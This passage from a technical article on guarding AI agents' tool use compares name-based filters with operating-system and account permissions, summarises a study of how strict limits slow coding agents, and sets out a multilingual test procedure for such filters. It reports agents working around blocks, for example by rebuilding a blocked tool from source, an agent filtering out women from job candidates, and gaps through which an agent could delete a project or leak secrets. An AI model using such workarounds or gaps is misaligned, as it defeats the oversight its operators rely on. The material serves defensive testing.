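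Writing such a gate is difficult. Reviews of two earlier versions found 14 security faults, and the final version still had a known gap in a mode that lets the agent write files. Li proved that ShellPlan runs only the plan it has authorised, but the limits on what the plan can change assume that the specified programs behave as described. These limits don't cover a project's own code. When the policy allowed agents to run a project's tests, 44 of 398 admitted commands had effects outside the read-only policy, and the tests caused all of these effects.

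### Permissions that ignore names

An operating system can refuse to delete a file no matter which program tries to delete it. In Li's tests, as long as no allow rule switched it off, one product's read-only sandbox prevented lasting file changes in all 116 cases from three sets of attacks, without needing to recognise any of the commands.

Account permissions do the same for databases and online services. If `run_query` connects through a read-only account, a query that erases a table fails, while harmless queries run. The limit also stops `eliminar_cliente` if it uses that account. Someone still has to check stored procedures, because many databases let a procedure run with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's.

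In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much such limits hinder coding agents. They ran 12 combinations of model and agent program on 89 tasks, with three attempts at each task. The strictest setting allowed connections only to a fixed list of sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights.

For every combination, the success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest cost increase. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade.

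The losses were concentrated in tasks whose standard solution no longer worked.

| Tasks | Number | Success without limits | Success with strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard solution still works | 50 | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| Only another solution works | 32 | 70.3% | 54.5% |

A team can therefore estimate much of the disruption from proposed limits in advance by rerunning known solutions under them. It can then grant the access needed for ordinary work before users ask for exceptions.

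Agents seldom gave up when they hit a limit. Researchers who closely read 200 runs on two tasks attributed nearly all of the extra cost to workarounds, such as rebuilding a blocked tool from its source code. Unlike a keyword filter's block on one tool, operating-system limits apply to any program the agent starts, so a workaround takes time and money but doesn't escape them.

Davidovich and colleagues didn't measure how much harm the limits prevent. Their strict setting also left the working folders writable and didn't restrict which files agents could read, so an agent could still have deleted the project it was working on or sent a readable secret to a permitted site.

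### Where meaning still matters

An agent that handles job applications needs permission to search candidate records, but it can use the same permission to exclude women, as one model did in the tests by Bonás and colleagues. Both searches only read the database, so a rule based on effects can't distinguish them. A rule against filtering by `gender` might also block a recruiter who legitimately uses that field to check whether a shortlist is balanced.

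Permissions also can't prevent a permitted action that the user didn't want. An agent with permission to delete customer records can delete the wrong one, and an agent with permission to pay invoices can pay a fraudulent one. Teams still need a classifier or a human reviewer for these decisions. If effect-based rules handle the clear cases, a human reviewer sees fewer prompts and may consider each one more carefully.

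### A test for language and naming gaps

Whichever rules a team chooses, it can test them with the following procedure.

**1. Tool catalogue.** The catalogue should list every tool the agent can call, with its arguments and any fixed options, including general-purpose tools and the stored procedures or saved routines they can start. It should be redone after updates. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that half of the MCP servers with several versions had changed what they advertise, and that two in five had done so silently.

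**2. Each tool's label should reflect its observed effect.** Developers can find this effect by running the tool on a test copy of the system with several different arguments and comparing the data before and after, much as Chen and Lin did for shell commands. Running a tool can reveal effects that reading its code misses. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a code scanner found problems in both vulnerable Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript ones, which it couldn't properly read. Running the servers exposed problems in all nine. A test run can still miss effects that occur later or only with unusual arguments, so someone who knows the tool should review the label.

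**3. Writing variants.** Testers copy each destructive tool under other names, leaving the code unchanged. The names should cover the languages that developers use, common synonyms, other spellings and the company's own jargon. Argument values need the same kinds of variants, which should also cover the languages of users and documents.

**4. Speakers can check the translations.** It helps to ask people who do the work in each language what they would call the operation before showing them a translation. This can turn up words that a dictionary or an LLM wouldn't suggest, as well as harmless words that contain them.

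**5. Pair each variant with a harmless twin.** The twin should look similar but do no damage, as in these examples.

| Kind of variant | Destructive tool | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| English | `delete_customer` | `list_deleted_customers` |
| Spanish | `eliminar_cliente` | `listar_clientes_eliminados` (list deleted customers) |
| Synonym | `purge_archive` | `show_purge_schedule` |
| German spelling | `kunde_loeschen` | `feuerloescher_liste` (list of fire extinguishers) |
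| Jargon | `void_invoice` | `list_void_invoices` |

**6. Tests should run the whole system.** They should use the same format as real calls, and be repeated if a model makes the decision, because its verdict can vary. They should also record what happens after a block, including whether a reviewer approves the call or the agent finds another way to do the same thing.

**7. The team should report misses and false blocks separately for each language.** It should show the number of trials next to each rate. If it knows how often agents use each name, it should also report the share of calls.

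The harmless twins show whether a safeguard can tell dangerous actions from safe ones. Nawal and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones and found that this ability weakened in Igbo. The twins also reveal when a filter blocks nearly everything in a language.

### What zero misses can show

A filter that misses nothing in a small test may still have a substantial miss rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

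upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound for 60 trials is 4.9%, so a filter that misses almost one destructive call in 20 could still catch all 60. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. A bound of 1% takes about 300 trials with no misses.

The trials have to be in the language the claim is about. The results below are made up and assume a test with 130 destructive calls and no misses.

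| Language | Destructive calls missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 of 60 | 4.9% | 1 of 60 |
| Spanish | 0 of 10 | 25.9% | 0 of 10 |
| Hindi | 0 of 60 | 4.9% | 41 of 60 |

Pooling all 130 calls would give an upper bound of 2.3% and obscure how little the test shows about Spanish. The filter also had no misses in Hindi, but it blocks so many harmless calls that people would soon stop using it.

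The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the calls that matter. Sixty forms of one verb are much weaker evidence than 60 names from different parts of a company. ShellPlan's 0 of 4,174 would give a bound of 0.07%, but 2,685 of those cases were automatic variations, so the result is weak evidence about kinds of attack that Li didn't include. Names that a team invents have the same limitation, because people tend to test the words they already know. The test is more likely to include words missing from the list if the team draws some trials at random from real logs and asks people outside the team to suggest others.
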